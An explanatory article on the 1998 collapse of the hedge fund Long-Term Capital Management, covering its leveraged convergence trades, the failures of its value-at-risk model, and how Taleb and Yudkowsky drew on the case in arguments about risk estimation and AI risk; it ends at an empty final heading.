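# The 1998 Long-Term Capital Management collapse as a lesson about AI risk models

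## What was Long-Term Capital Management, and how did it fail?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, meaning a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and very rich individuals. It began trading in February 1994 and came within days of bankruptcy in September 1998. Its founder, John Meriwether, had made his name trading bonds at the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers, and his partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. In August 1998 the fund lost 44 percent of its capital, far more than its risk model had made plausible. Fourteen banks and securities firms took it over the next month, after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called them together. Writers on AI risk now cite the case as a warning against trusting formal risk models and the experts who vouch for them. (People usually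 speak of LTCM's "collapse", though strictly the fund never defaulted. The banks stepped in first.)

### The partners

Most of the founders came from Salomon's arbitrage group, which Meriwether headed. Traders use "arbitrage" to mean trying to profit from small price differences between similar assets. *Arbitrage* (MacKenzie, 2006), a book chapter that draws on interviews with several of the partners, describes how Meriwether filled a trading floor of "roughneck" types with people who had academic training. One early recruit was Eric Rosenfeld, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School whose doctorate Merton had supervised. Meriwether also talked Scholes into a sabbatical at Salomon over a late-night dinner at a 1990 conference, according to *John Meriwether by the numbers* (Muehring, 1996), a magazine profile published when the fund was at its most successful.

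Meriwether left Salomon in 1991 amid a scandal over another trader's rigged bids for Treasury bonds. Several of his former traders joined him at the new firm in Greenwich, Connecticut, as did Merton, Scholes and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A finance professor who knew many of them told Muehring that they were "in effect the best finance faculty in the world".

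The prizewinning theory had less to do with LTCM's trading than it may seem. Merton and Scholes won the Nobel for a method of pricing options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something later at a set price. LTCM did trade options on a large scale, but MacKenzie points out that a trader could spot many of the fund's opportunities without any sophisticated model. Harvard Magazine's *Risk without Reward* recounts that on the day the prize was announced, Merton warned that being able to measure risk does not mean being able to eliminate it.

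### Convergence trades and leverage

LTCM's basic business was the convergence trade, in which a trader buys one asset and sells a similar, more expensive one short, to profit when their prices draw together. In the textbook example, which uses US Treasury bonds, traders pay a little extra for the most recently issued 30-year bond because they can always sell it quickly. The bond from the previous issue is backed by the same government and matures only slightly sooner, yet it costs a bit less. A newer issue will soon replace today's new bond, and its premium should then fade. So the trader buys the older bond and sells the newer one short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. If interest rates jump in the meantime, both bonds fall by about the same amount, and the loss on the older bond roughly cancels the gain on the short sale. The trader's profit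 therefore depends mainly on whether the gap between the two prices narrows.

MacKenzie reports that in the 1990s the gap between the bonds' yields (their annual returns at current prices) was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point, and often much less. By ordinary bond arithmetic, a tenth of a point on a 30-year bond is worth about 1.4 percent of its price. A trader who puts $1,000 into the older bond and waits for the whole gap to close therefore makes only about $14, before borrowing costs.

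Leverage makes the strategy profitable enough to be a business. A fund's leverage is the ratio of its total positions to its own capital, and borrowing multiplies both gains and losses. At 25 to 1, ignoring interest on the loans, a 1 percent gain on the positions is a 25 percent gain on the capital, and a 4 percent loss wipes out the capital.

Traders mostly get this leverage through repurchase agreements, or "repo". The trader borrows money to buy a bond and gives the lender the bond as collateral, which the lender may keep if the trader fails to repay. The lender lends slightly less than the bond is worth, as protection against a fall in its price, and the difference is called the haircut. The haircut on US government bonds was usually around 2 percent, so a fund could buy $100 of bonds with about $2 of its own money.

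MacKenzie describes one of LTCM's trades in detail. It used interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange income streams on the same notional sum, typically a fixed rate of interest for a floating one. The fixed rate on a swap is normally slightly above the yield on a government bond of similar length, and LTCM bet on a change in that difference, the "swap spread". The position was $5 billion, but LTCM committed only $100–125 million of its own capital, with about $50 million for the haircut and $50–75 million as a reserve against temporary losses. Its leverage was therefore between 40 to 1 and 50 to 1. In eight months or less the trade made $35 million, or 0.7 percent of the position and 28 to 35 percent of the capital behind it.

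A trade like this has to pay off if the fund can hold it until the bond matures and the swap expires, but it may not pay off soon, and the fund has to survive until it does. LTCM and its counterparties, the banks and firms on the other side of its swaps and loans, revalued their contracts daily at market prices, and the side whose position had lost value gave the other collateral. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in its official US inquiry, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), notes that when prices swing violently, demands for collateral can leave a highly leveraged trader very little time to find cash. The partners understood that gaps could widen before they closed. Partly for this reason, they made investors leave their money in for at least three years, which is where the "Long-Term" in the name comes from.

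### The record to the end of 1997

The fund performed very well for almost four years. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) reports returns after fees of 19.9 percent in the shortened first year, 42.8 percent in 1995, 40.8 percent in 1996 and 17.1 percent in 1997. The fees were among the highest in the industry, at 2 percent of assets a year plus a quarter of new profits. Before fees, the fund made about 59 percent in 1995 and 61.5 percent in 1996.

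The steadiness of the fund's returns impressed professionals more. They often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of how much they vary. A portfolio manager at the investment firm Pimco told Muehring that a manager who can sustain a ratio of 1 is doing well. One LTCM investor had calculated that the fund's ratio over its first 31 months was 4.35. In the same article, Muehring asked how long the partners could go on like this "before suffering some spectacular crash", though the question seems more like a rhetorical flourish than a forecast.

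By August 1997 the fund held $126 billion in assets on $6.7 billion of its own capital. Good trades were getting harder to find, partly because other firms had adopted the same strategies. At the end of the year LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by about 36 percent, to $4.8 billion. It apparently did not shrink its positions to match. The Working Group describes this as a decision to raise leverage by reducing capital instead of by buying more. MacKenzie puts the ratio of assets to capital in early 1998 at around 27 to 1, within its range of 14 to 31 since mid-1994. That was no higher than the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of 1998, but LTCM was an outlier among big hedge funds. Most hedge funds that filed reports with the US futures regulator had less than $2 of assets for each dollar of capital.

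### July to September 1998

LTCM had a poor start to 1998, and things got worse in July. The Travelers Corporation now owned Salomon Brothers, and its chairman, Sanford Weill, was unhappy with the US arbitrage desk that Meriwether's group had left. By June the desk was down about $200 million for the year, and on July 7 Salomon announced that it would close the desk. A different department sold off the desk's positions, and it sold fast because it was not accountable for the losses. Many of those positions resembled LTCM's, and the sales moved prices against everyone who held them, as Salomon's head of global arbitrage later told MacKenzie. At the end of July LTCM had $4.1 billion of capital, about 15 percent less than in January.

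On August 17 Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued the ruble. Investors had known that Russia was in trouble, but many expected it to print rubles to pay its ruble debts, as governments can. The first reaction was mild, and the US stock market rose that day. LTCM had little money in Russia and lost little there, but the default hurt it indirectly. Western investors had insured themselves against a falling ruble through contracts with Russian banks, and the Russian government now froze those banks' foreign obligations for three months. Firms with losses in Russia sold other holdings to raise cash. Rumors spread that the investment bank Lehman Brothers was about to fail. Investors everywhere rushed to buy whatever was safest and easiest to sell, which traders call a flight to quality.

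For LTCM this was close to the worst possible direction. In most of its trades it owned the less popular asset of a pair and had sold the more popular one short, so the gaps it needed to narrow were widening. Edwards gives the example of emerging-market debt, where the extra yield that investors demanded over US Treasury bonds rose from 6 percentage points in July to 17 by September 10. On Friday, August 21, LTCM lost $550 million, more than 13 percent of the capital it had held three weeks earlier. Swap spreads in the United States and Britain had widened sharply, and a merger between two technology companies, on which the fund had bet heavily, had fallen through. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August as a whole.

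The losses left the fund with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, or leverage of about 54 to 1. Nobody had chosen this ratio; leverage rises automatically when a fund's capital shrinks and its positions do not.

Even so, LTCM was not yet bankrupt. It had around $4 billion in working capital, including a bank credit line, and needed only $2.1 billion of it to finance its positions. On paper, its trades had also become better bets. MacKenzie uses the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, which shared the income of a single oil business in a fixed ratio. Royal Dutch shares had traded about 8 percent above the level this ratio implied, and LTCM had bet that this premium would shrink. During the crisis, the premium rose past 17 percent. It disappeared in the spring of 2001.

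On September 2 Meriwether faxed investors a letter about the fund's performance in August. He acknowledged a loss of 52 percent since January and invited them to put in more money, saying the opportunities were now among the best the fund had seen. He meant the letter to be private, but by Merton's account it was on the internet five minutes later. LTCM was known to own some "hurricane bonds", securities that pass the risk of storm damage from insurers to investors. Their price fell by 20 percent that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely.

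Many of LTCM's assets were hardly being traded, so they had no clear market price, and counterparties had good reason to choose valuations that let them demand more collateral from the fund. The extra collateral would protect them if LTCM failed and could be returned if it survived. The worst case was a large set of five-year stock-index options that LTCM had sold. Such options are worth more when traders expect bigger swings in share prices. One banker admitted that his bank preferred to value them as if the swings would be 40 percent a year, when 30 was also defensible. Unfavorable valuations on these options cost LTCM around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. The Working Group concluded that by September 21, another bad turn in the markets could have caused a default within two days.

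### The rescue

The New York Fed, the arm of the central bank that deals with Wall Street, had no authority over hedge funds. Its president, William McDonough, had known about LTCM's troubles since the partners called him in early September. On Sunday, September 20, a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury went to Greenwich to look at LTCM's books and found positions much larger than market participants had imagined.

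In his testimony to Congress on October 1, McDonough (1998) said that losses to LTCM's counterparties, which might have reached several billion dollars, would not by themselves have justified getting involved. He feared that if LTCM defaulted, its more than 75 counterparties would all try to close out hundreds of billions of dollars in transactions at once, moving prices sharply and hurting investors with no connection to the fund. He thought some credit markets might stop working for a day or more, at a time when events in August had already frightened lenders. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, agreed that the timing mattered. He told the same committee that the fund's plight "might scarcely have caused a ripple" 18 months before (Greenspan, 1998, *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*).

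Bankruptcy law made the danger worse. A court normally freezes a bankrupt firm's assets so that creditors cannot rush to seize them. Edwards explains that US law exempted derivatives, such as swaps and options, from this freeze. After any default by LTCM, its counterparties could have cancelled their contracts and sold the collateral they held, even if LTCM had filed for bankruptcy.

On the morning of September 22, the New York Fed brought together Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and the Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. Working groups studied whether the firms could take LTCM's bond or stock positions out of the fund and decided that neither was feasible. That left a joint investment by the main creditors, which all of them regarded as a last resort.

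The next morning, an investor group led by Warren Buffett made what seemed to be a better offer. It proposed to buy out the owners for $250 million and then put in $3.75 billion, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. LTCM had until 12:30 p.m. to answer, and the deadline passed without a deal. Meriwether said he could not get the necessary approvals in time. Edwards says we may never know, but wonders whether Meriwether was instead playing "chicken" with the New York Fed, since the Buffett plan would have removed him and left the partners with a smaller share.

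The creditors returned to their own plan and agreed on it that evening. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion and received 90 percent of the fund, while two others in the talks declined. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, so the firms were protecting their own money. The Federal Reserve provided a meeting room and encouraged the firms. Neither it nor the Treasury lent or guaranteed anything, and Greenspan insisted that this was "not a government bailout". He conceded that any official help, even this indirect, may lead others to take bigger risks because they expect to be rescued.

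The old owners kept a tenth of the fund, worth about $400 million. The partners were close to personal ruin. Their stakes, worth $1.6 billion earlier in the year, had reportedly shrunk to about $30 million. They stayed on to run the portfolio under a committee of the new owners, with limited salaries and no bonuses. Markets remained unsettled until the Federal Reserve made an emergency cut in interest rates on October 15. Then many of the trades began to recover, and the fund reportedly made more than $700 million in the months after the rescue. By the end of 1999, according to Fleming and Liu, the consortium had sold most of the remaining positions and got back the last of its money.

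## What did the fund's risk model get wrong?

LTCM's model assumed that prices would keep moving about as much as they had in the previous few years, and that the fund's many trades would seldom lose money together. Both assumptions failed in August 1998. People still disagree about why. Some think the partners trusted the model too much, and others think rival firms changed the markets the model described by copying LTCM's trades.

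### How the model worked

Like the world's leading banks, LTCM measured its risk with value-at-risk, or VaR. A portfolio's VaR is the loss that, with a set probability, it should not exceed over a set period. If a fund's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $105 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more it could lose on those days.

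A common way to calculate VaR starts from the standard deviation, or sigma, of the portfolio's gains and losses. Under the normal distribution (the bell curve), a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations occurs about 1% of the time. Rahl's *Value-at-Risk*, a fund manager's critique of the method, reports that LTCM told its investors to expect a daily standard deviation of $45 million, on capital of about $5 billion. Multiplying by 2.33 gives the VaR of $105 million. Over a month, good and bad days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. For 21 trading days, the standard deviation is $206 million and the VaR is $480 million.

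A fund with thousands of positions also has to estimate how they move together. Correlation measures this on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Case Study*, a teaching note on the fund, points out that within each trade, the asset LTCM bought and the one it sold short had to be highly correlated so that general market moves would cancel. But the trades had to have little correlation with one another, so that a bad month for one would be an ordinary month for the rest. This seemed a safe assumption, because the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell has no obvious connection to the Italian bond market, or to the chance that a merger between two American technology companies falls through.

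The partners gave MacKenzie the model's main inputs. In five years of data, the correlations between trades were typically 0.1 or lower, but Meriwether said the fund cautiously assumed about 0.3. The fund also assumed that individual trades would be more volatile than they had been. The US swap spread had varied with a standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and the model used 15. With these inputs, the model predicted that the fund's value would vary by 14.5 percent a year. The actual figure was 11 percent, and the fund had told investors to expect 20. Anyone who checked the model against results before 1998 would have thought it too cautious.

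### How unlikely was the August loss?

Neither MacKenzie nor the partners calculate how unlikely August's 44 percent loss was under the normal curve, but their figures allow it. An annual standard deviation of 14.5 percent, divided by the square root of 12, gives a monthly one of about 4.2 percent. The August loss was therefore about 10.5 standard deviations. Under the normal curve, a loss that large would happen about once in 2 × 10²⁵ months, more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe.

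Published figures vary. Rahl gets 8.3 sigma by comparing the dollar loss with the $206 million above, which LTCM had calculated when it had more capital. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, cites the fund's estimate that a 45 percent loss in a month would be a 10-sigma event. Kolman's *LTCM Speaks*, an early 1999 article (reposted in 2007) pieced together from private presentations the partners gave after the rescue, puts the figure at 14. The differences hardly matter, because none of these numbers is a believable measure of how unlikely such a loss was.

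Suppose someone in July saw only a one-in-a-million chance that the model was badly wrong, and that even if it was, a loss like August's would happen in only one month in a thousand. The chance of both a wrong model and such a loss is then one in a billion, which is still about 20 quadrillion times the chance of such a loss if the model was right. So the sensible response to a 10-sigma loss is to drop the model, and the 10-sigma figure is no guide to how rare such months are.

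Part of the trouble is the normal curve itself. Market prices have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much likelier than the curve implies. Rahl counted the daily moves of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, from 1896 to 2011:

| Size of daily move | Days the normal curve predicts | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 sigma | 78 | 480 |
| Over 4 sigma | about 2 | 202 |
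| Over 5 sigma | 0.02 | 87 |
| Over 6 sigma | 0.00006 | 48 |
| Over 8 sigma | practically 0 | 20 |

An obvious fix is to use a more pessimistic distribution, and LTCM did try more conservative statistics. According to Kolman, these cut one estimate of how long the fund would have to wait to lose half its portfolio from 10³⁰ days to 10⁹ days, which is still about four million years of trading. Rahl objects that nobody can determine how fat the tails are, because the answer depends so much on the period. Kurtosis, a standard measure of tail fatness, is 3 for a normal curve. For the Dow it was 4.6 in the 1970s and 70.9 in the 1980s. The 1980s figure was so high mostly because of the crash on October 19, 1987.

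### Larger moves, all at once

During the crisis, the correlations between LTCM's trades jumped to around 0.7, as the partner Richard Leahy told MacKenzie. It is tempting to blame this for the whole loss, but the arithmetic does not allow it. Take a fund with N positions of equal size, each with volatility s, and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The volatility of the whole portfolio is

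s × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

Adding positions keeps reducing the risk if ρ is 0, but has no effect if ρ is 1. For an illustrative portfolio of 20 positions, far simpler than LTCM's real one, the formula gives a risk of 0.38s at a correlation of 0.1, 0.58s at 0.3 and 0.85s at 0.7. LTCM's safety margin, from 0.1 to 0.3, was therefore substantial. A further jump from 0.3 to 0.7 raises risk by a factor of about 1.5.

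That would reduce the loss from 10.5 sigma to about 7.2 sigma, which a normal distribution would still produce only once in hundreds of billions of years. For August to be a 3-sigma month, which might occur every 60 years, each position would also have to be about 2.4 times as volatile as the model assumed.

Individual prices moved far more than the model assumed. A standard deviation of 15 basis points a year works out to less than one basis point a day. By Kolman's account, swap spreads moved 21 basis points on the morning of August 21, when they had never before moved more than two or three in two days. A McGraw Hill textbook case reports that the 10-year swap spread reached almost one percentage point in September, four to five times its level over the previous six years. The Working Group found that other firms also lost far more in single markets than was probable under their models,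 which were fitted to calmer periods.

The model also assumed that LTCM could sell its positions. After losses in May and June, the partners decided to cut the expected daily swing from $45 million to about $34 million. Kolman reports that instead of trimming every position equally, they sold the trades that looked least attractive, which tended to be the easiest to sell, and kept the ones with the highest expected returns, which tended to be the hardest. The fund was now safer by the model's measure, because the model did not account for how hard each asset was to sell. Actual daily swings soon reached $100 million or more.

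### Using one set of estimates twice

Jorion (2000) argues in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short span of historical data and concentrated its bets. Lowenstein, quoted in Peter's (2006) review of *When Genius Failed*, writes that one of the price moves that stunned the traders had also happened in 1987 and 1992, but "Long-Term's models didn't go back that far." Rahl, drawing on Jorion, notes that data from another recent period would have given a daily standard deviation of $200 million instead of $45 million. The $550 million loss on August 21 would then have been a 2.75-sigma event, which can be expected every year or two.

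LTCM's portfolio was diversified by country and type of asset, but Feridun argues that in most markets the fund was making basically the same bet on credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for riskier debt.

Jorion argues that LTCM used the same covariance matrix to choose its positions and to measure their risk. A covariance matrix is a table that records how much each asset's price varies and how each pair of assets moves together. A table estimated from a limited history contains errors, so some trades will look safer in it than they are. A fund that wants the most return for each unit of measured risk will buy more of those trades, and checking its portfolio against the same table won't reveal the mistake. Measured risk will therefore be too low even if the original errors were random.

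The errors are systematic, though, because some trades look much safer than they are. Jorion compares LTCM's positions to selling options, where the seller collects a steady premium but occasionally pays out a large sum. A trade that loses $150 in one month out of 120, on average, and earns $1 in all the others loses money in the long run. Yet there is about a 60 percent chance that a five-year record contains no bad month, in which case it shows a steady profit with zero volatility. A fund that relied on that record would borrow as much as it could to buy more. Raising the volatility estimate by a quarter as a safety margin would not help, because the estimate would still be zero.

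MacKenzie maintains that the partners used their models as a guide and did not simply obey them. This only partly weakens Jorion's diagnosis, because a trader who likes trades with a smooth record will gradually move toward the same positions even without using a covariance matrix.

### Overconfidence or imitation?

Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* (2000), a widely read book on the fund, puts much of the blame on the partners' overconfidence. In his account, they were too certain of their mathematics, and the professors among them overlooked how people behave in markets, which are not always reasonable.

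Several readers think Lowenstein's own reporting is evidence against this. In a review of *When Genius Failed* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Feldman (2000) points out that the partners in the book debate some trades for weeks, and seem to know that the future may not resemble the past and that selling illiquid assets quickly would be costly. According to Capital Gains' *The Real Lesson of Long-Term Capital Management*, which draws on a later book by the partner Victor Haghani, the firm warned investors in an October 1994 memo that its worst expected losses were bigger than the models implied.

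MacKenzie makes the fullest case that LTCM's traders did not trust their models blindly. They had often built the models themselves and knew the likely faults better than anyone. They added the safety margins because they did not trust the raw numbers. They also ran stress tests, which estimate the effect of a specified extreme event but not its likelihood. Their scenarios included a huge stock-market crash, a default by Italy, a devaluation by China and the failure of European monetary union. LTCM bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default and set cash aside in case lenders suddenly demanded bigger haircuts.

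MacKenzie instead blames imitation, which began while Meriwether's group was still at Salomon. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the mid-1980s, recalled that when rivals saw Meriwether buying a bond that their own models rated unattractive, they would tinker with the models until the bond looked good. LTCM's profits encouraged more imitation, and by 1998 many banks and hedge funds each held part of what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping trades. When these trades lost money, some firms sold, and each sale widened the price gaps for everyone else. Some sold because their managers lost their nerve, others because investors were about to withdraw money or because a trading desk had reached its VaR limit and had to cut its positions. VaR limits, which were meant to control risk, may therefore have added to the selling.

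MacKenzie tests this imitation thesis against a simpler explanation, that investors everywhere rushed to safety. A rush to safety alone should have moved similar prices by similar amounts in different countries. Between early summer and September, swap spreads widened by 23 basis points in the United States and 40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet on their narrowing. They widened by only 7 in Japan, where its positions offset each other, and by 6 in France, where it had bet the other way. MacKenzie could find price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine fit the imitation thesis, and five conflict with a rush to safety alone. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 provided something like a natural experiment, because they set off another rush to safety when perhaps a tenth as much money was in these trades. Meriwether's new fund ended that month about where it had started.

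This evidence is good but has weaknesses. The price data came from Meriwether's new fund, and much of the testimony came from people with reputations to repair. In an interview published by the bookseller Powell's, Lowenstein says that some of the partners asked him to change parts of his book because it might hurt their fund-raising. As MacKenzie acknowledges, the pattern also can't distinguish sales by imitators from the September run on LTCM itself, since both would have hit the same assets.

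Jorion disputes the part about VaR. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), he argues that the VaR-based capital rules for banks responded too slowly to force anyone into panic selling. He also cites a finding that the daily trading results of six US commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000, which suggests that their positions were not nearly identical. But this is an average over 27 months, and it could easily hide a few weeks of much higher correlation. LTCM's own figure of 0.1 was the same kind of average. Nervous managers and departing investors can also cause a wave of selling even when capital rules don't force it.

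MacKenzie has the stronger argument on the narrow question of blind faith. But his thesis does not clear the partners, because they knew that others were copying them and misjudged how the copiers would behave. "We put very little emphasis on what other leveraged players were doing," Haghani told the journalist Michael Lewis, in a remark that Kolman quotes, because the partners expected those players to act as they would. LTCM thought that wider gaps would attract buyers. This is close to Lowenstein's complaint about professors who overlooked how people behave.

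The stress tests seem to have had the same gap. The scenarios MacKenzie lists are all shocks from outside, and none involves every firm with LTCM's trades selling at once. There was a recent precedent in 1994, when investors with losses in Italian, Spanish and Australian bonds sold off German ones, which were easier to sell. Kolman suspects LTCM's risk managers may have run a scenario of this kind and then dismissed it as unlikely.

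The correlation of 0.1 was probably accurate for the years it came from. The trades had little in common economically, but they increasingly had the same owners, and five years of prices could not show what would happen when those owners all needed cash. LTCM's size made this worse. Dunbar argues in *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* that the theory required thousands of investors, but these markets really had only LTCM and a few investment banks. A longer history would have helped with estimating the size of price moves, but less with correlation, because there had probably never been so much borrowed money in these trades before. A 2024 column on Models and Risk, a site on financial risk, argues more generally that crises do the most damage when banks suddenly switch from pursuing profit to trying to survive, and that this switch undermines statistical analysis.

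The partners have become more self-critical with time. In early 1999 they still argued that nothing in the historical data could have prepared them. In August 2000 Meriwether told the Wall Street Journal that "our whole approach was fundamentally flawed", according to Investment Executive's *Meriwether admits mistakes in Long Term Capital debacle*. Scholes has since told the trade publication Risk.net that the fund had "too much risk to be sustainable". According to Rahl, Eric Rosenfeld conceded in 2009 that if LTCM had survived 1998, the 2007–2008 crisis would have destroyed it far more spectacularly.

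Haghani had put 80 percent of his family's wealth into the fund. In Powell (2023), *What LTCM co-founder Victor Haghani learned from its collapse*, he says he always knew there was a small chance of disaster, and that his mistake was staking too much on avoiding it. By early 1999, the partners had reached a similar view of the fund's own positions. Kolman reports that they estimated halving these positions would not have saved LTCM, but that it might have narrowly survived with core positions a quarter of the size.

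## How did the collapse become an argument about AI?

LTCM entered the literature on AI risk mainly through Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader turned essayist who attacked value-at-risk before the fund failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used Taleb's example in a survey of how people misjudge threats to humanity. Few other works on AI risk discuss the fund by name, though many use Taleb's general argument.

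### Taleb's case against steady winners

One trading-floor rule of thumb in Taleb's *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997) is that traders with a steady income "tend to blow up", while those with frequent losses seldom do. A steady income often comes from collecting small payments for bearing the risk of a large, rare loss, which looks like skill until the loss occurs. Taleb's testimony to Congress, *Report on The Risks of Financial Modeling, VaR and the Economic Breakdown* (2009), gives the example of a trader who collects eleven bonuses and then loses everything the strategy ever made. The trader keeps the bonuses, and shareholders and taxpayers bear the loss. Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that competition makes this worse, because the firm most exposed to a rare disaster can look like the fittest one.

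LTCM did look like a steady winner. *Risk Budgeting*, a handbook for investment managers, notes that its returns varied less than the US stock market's while it was making nearly 30 percent a year. The part about bonuses fits less well, because the partners seem to have believed in what they were doing, and they had most of their own wealth in the fund and lost nearly all of it.

Taleb argues that data are scarcest for the rare events that matter most. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) reckons that it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate how often a once-in-1,000-days event happens, and 15,000 days or more (about 60 years of trading) for a once-in-5,000-days event. LTCM based its correlations on five years of data. He illustrates the problem with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each meal strengthens the statistical evidence that humans care about turkeys, so the evidence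 is strongest just before the farmer kills the turkey. Taleb calls such an event a Black Swan, meaning that it lies outside what past experience led people to expect, has enormous consequences, and seems predictable afterwards.

On this view, VaR is worse than useless because it puts a precise number on something nobody can measure. In 1997 Taleb predicted that bankers would use it as an alibi, blaming a disaster on improbable events when they had really taken large risks they did not understand. By 2009 he was arguing that VaR harms even people who know its faults, because of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has already seen. His evidence is an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave sentences 50 percent longer when the dice came up high. Sentencing is quite different from trading, but LTCM's safety margins look a little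 like anchoring, since the partners distrusted their raw figures and still started from them.

Taleb thought the collapse should have discredited these methods. Regulators had let banks use their own VaR models in setting capital since the end of 1997, and they went on to promote the method after LTCM failed. Rickards (2009), who had been LTCM's general counsel, told the same congressional hearing that VaR had "cast a hypnotic spell" and reassured bankers and regulators in the immediate aftermath of the collapse. In 2004 Taleb had warned an audience of hedge fund managers that they faced something far worse than LTCM, and the crisis of 2007–2008 made his warning look accurate.

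### Jorion's defense of VaR

Taleb's 1997 article was a reply to Philippe Jorion, who later blamed LTCM's collapse on short data histories and concentrated bets. They agreed on many of the faults of value at risk (VaR), but Taleb wanted banks to suspend it, while Jorion wanted them to keep it and add other methods.

Jorion argued that VaR would have prevented two recent disasters, the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County in California and the derivatives losses of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. He also said that analysts can estimate the daily volatility of a price much more precisely than its daily return. Taleb replied that volatility itself changes too erratically for this to help. He blamed the disasters on extreme leverage, which anyone can check without estimating a probability. He wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each one, without assigning probabilities.

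After LTCM, Jorion conceded part of the argument. In a review of Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness*, Jorion (2001) put the fund among the traders whose positions resemble sold options, and agreed that recent data cannot measure infrequent risks. But he criticized Taleb's remedies. Taleb recommended buying options, which pay off in extreme events, because he thought they were usually too cheap. Jorion answered that much academic research had found them too expensive, even over long periods. He also pointed out that listing scenarios without probabilities is just stress testing, which works only as well as people can imagine the worst case.

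LTCM supports Jorion on this last point. The fund ran stress tests, but apparently none in which every firm with its trades sold at once. Taleb himself told Congress in 2009 that stress tests are suspect because people underestimate how extreme the extremes can be. He put more weight on leverage, which does not depend on anyone's model. This is a better safeguard, although a limit set by the ordinary standards of 1998 might not have stopped LTCM, whose leverage early that year was no higher than the average for the largest investment banks. (Taleb would presumably reply that the banks had too much of it as well.)

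### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* reviews psychological research for people who estimate the chance of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, nanotechnological war and physics disasters. The chapter appeared in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft already contained the passage on LTCM. The chapter mentions AI only occasionally, but its advice applies to any danger that has no track record.

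Yudkowsky introduces LTCM with a simple gamble that wins $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent. The average result per round is

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20

so nobody should play. Yet the chance of winning thirty rounds in a row is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. If a thousand people each play thirty rounds, about 545 of them will have a perfect record and $300. The others will be down by at least $710.

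It takes a long record to rule out such a gamble. The bet breaks even if the chance of losing is just under 1 percent. A player needs about 300 straight wins to be 95 percent confident that the true chance is lower. After 30 wins, a loss rate of 9 percent would still be compatible with the record at that level of confidence.

Unlike Yudkowsky's gamble, many of LTCM's trades were probably good bets, but the fund had borrowed too much to hold them until they paid off. Someone who stakes too much can be ruined even by bets that are all favorable on average, and no one would learn that from repeating Yudkowsky's gamble.

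Yudkowsky also writes that the markets of 1998 behaved "in a literally unprecedented fashion". Some of the moves were unprecedented in size, but the kind of event was not new. The partners had foreseen a flight to safe assets, and forced selling had hit bond markets as recently as 1994. LTCM is therefore a doubtful Black Swan by Taleb's own definition. He says that even the banking crisis of 2008 was not one, since he had seen it coming.

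The mistake does not much weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion. He asks why LTCM borrowed so heavily when history is full of surprises, and he advises preparing for unanticipated events in general, rather than only for a repeat of the last disaster. A fund with a quarter of the positions might have survived even if no one had imagined the right scenario.

Yudkowsky's chapter also describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge for flood risk. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24 percent thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57 percent called the city negligent, and explicitly telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference. Readers who find LTCM's recklessness obvious should probably be less confident in that judgment.

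The chapter's evidence about experts comes from studies unrelated to LTCM. In one, people answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the right number. About 20 ranges should have missed, but 426 did. In another, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the right height. All seven ranges missed, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time if the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent.

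Yudkowsky suggests treating an expert's "million to one" as closer to 20 to 1. He makes an exception for calculations from a precise, thoroughly confirmed model, such as the odds of winning a lottery. LTCM is most useful to his argument here, because the fund's probabilities looked like lottery odds, since they came from data and mathematics, but depended on the next few months resembling the last five years.

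He is also wary of detailed reassurances, such as a claim that a technology is no threat to humanity because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them would be fatal. Each reason makes the story more convincing but adds something that can go wrong. If each of the five is 90 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 59 percent. LTCM's safety similarly depended on its trades staying unrelated, its lenders staying patient and other investors buying when the gaps widened. These conditions were not independent, and all of them failed together in 1998.

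### Other uses of the case

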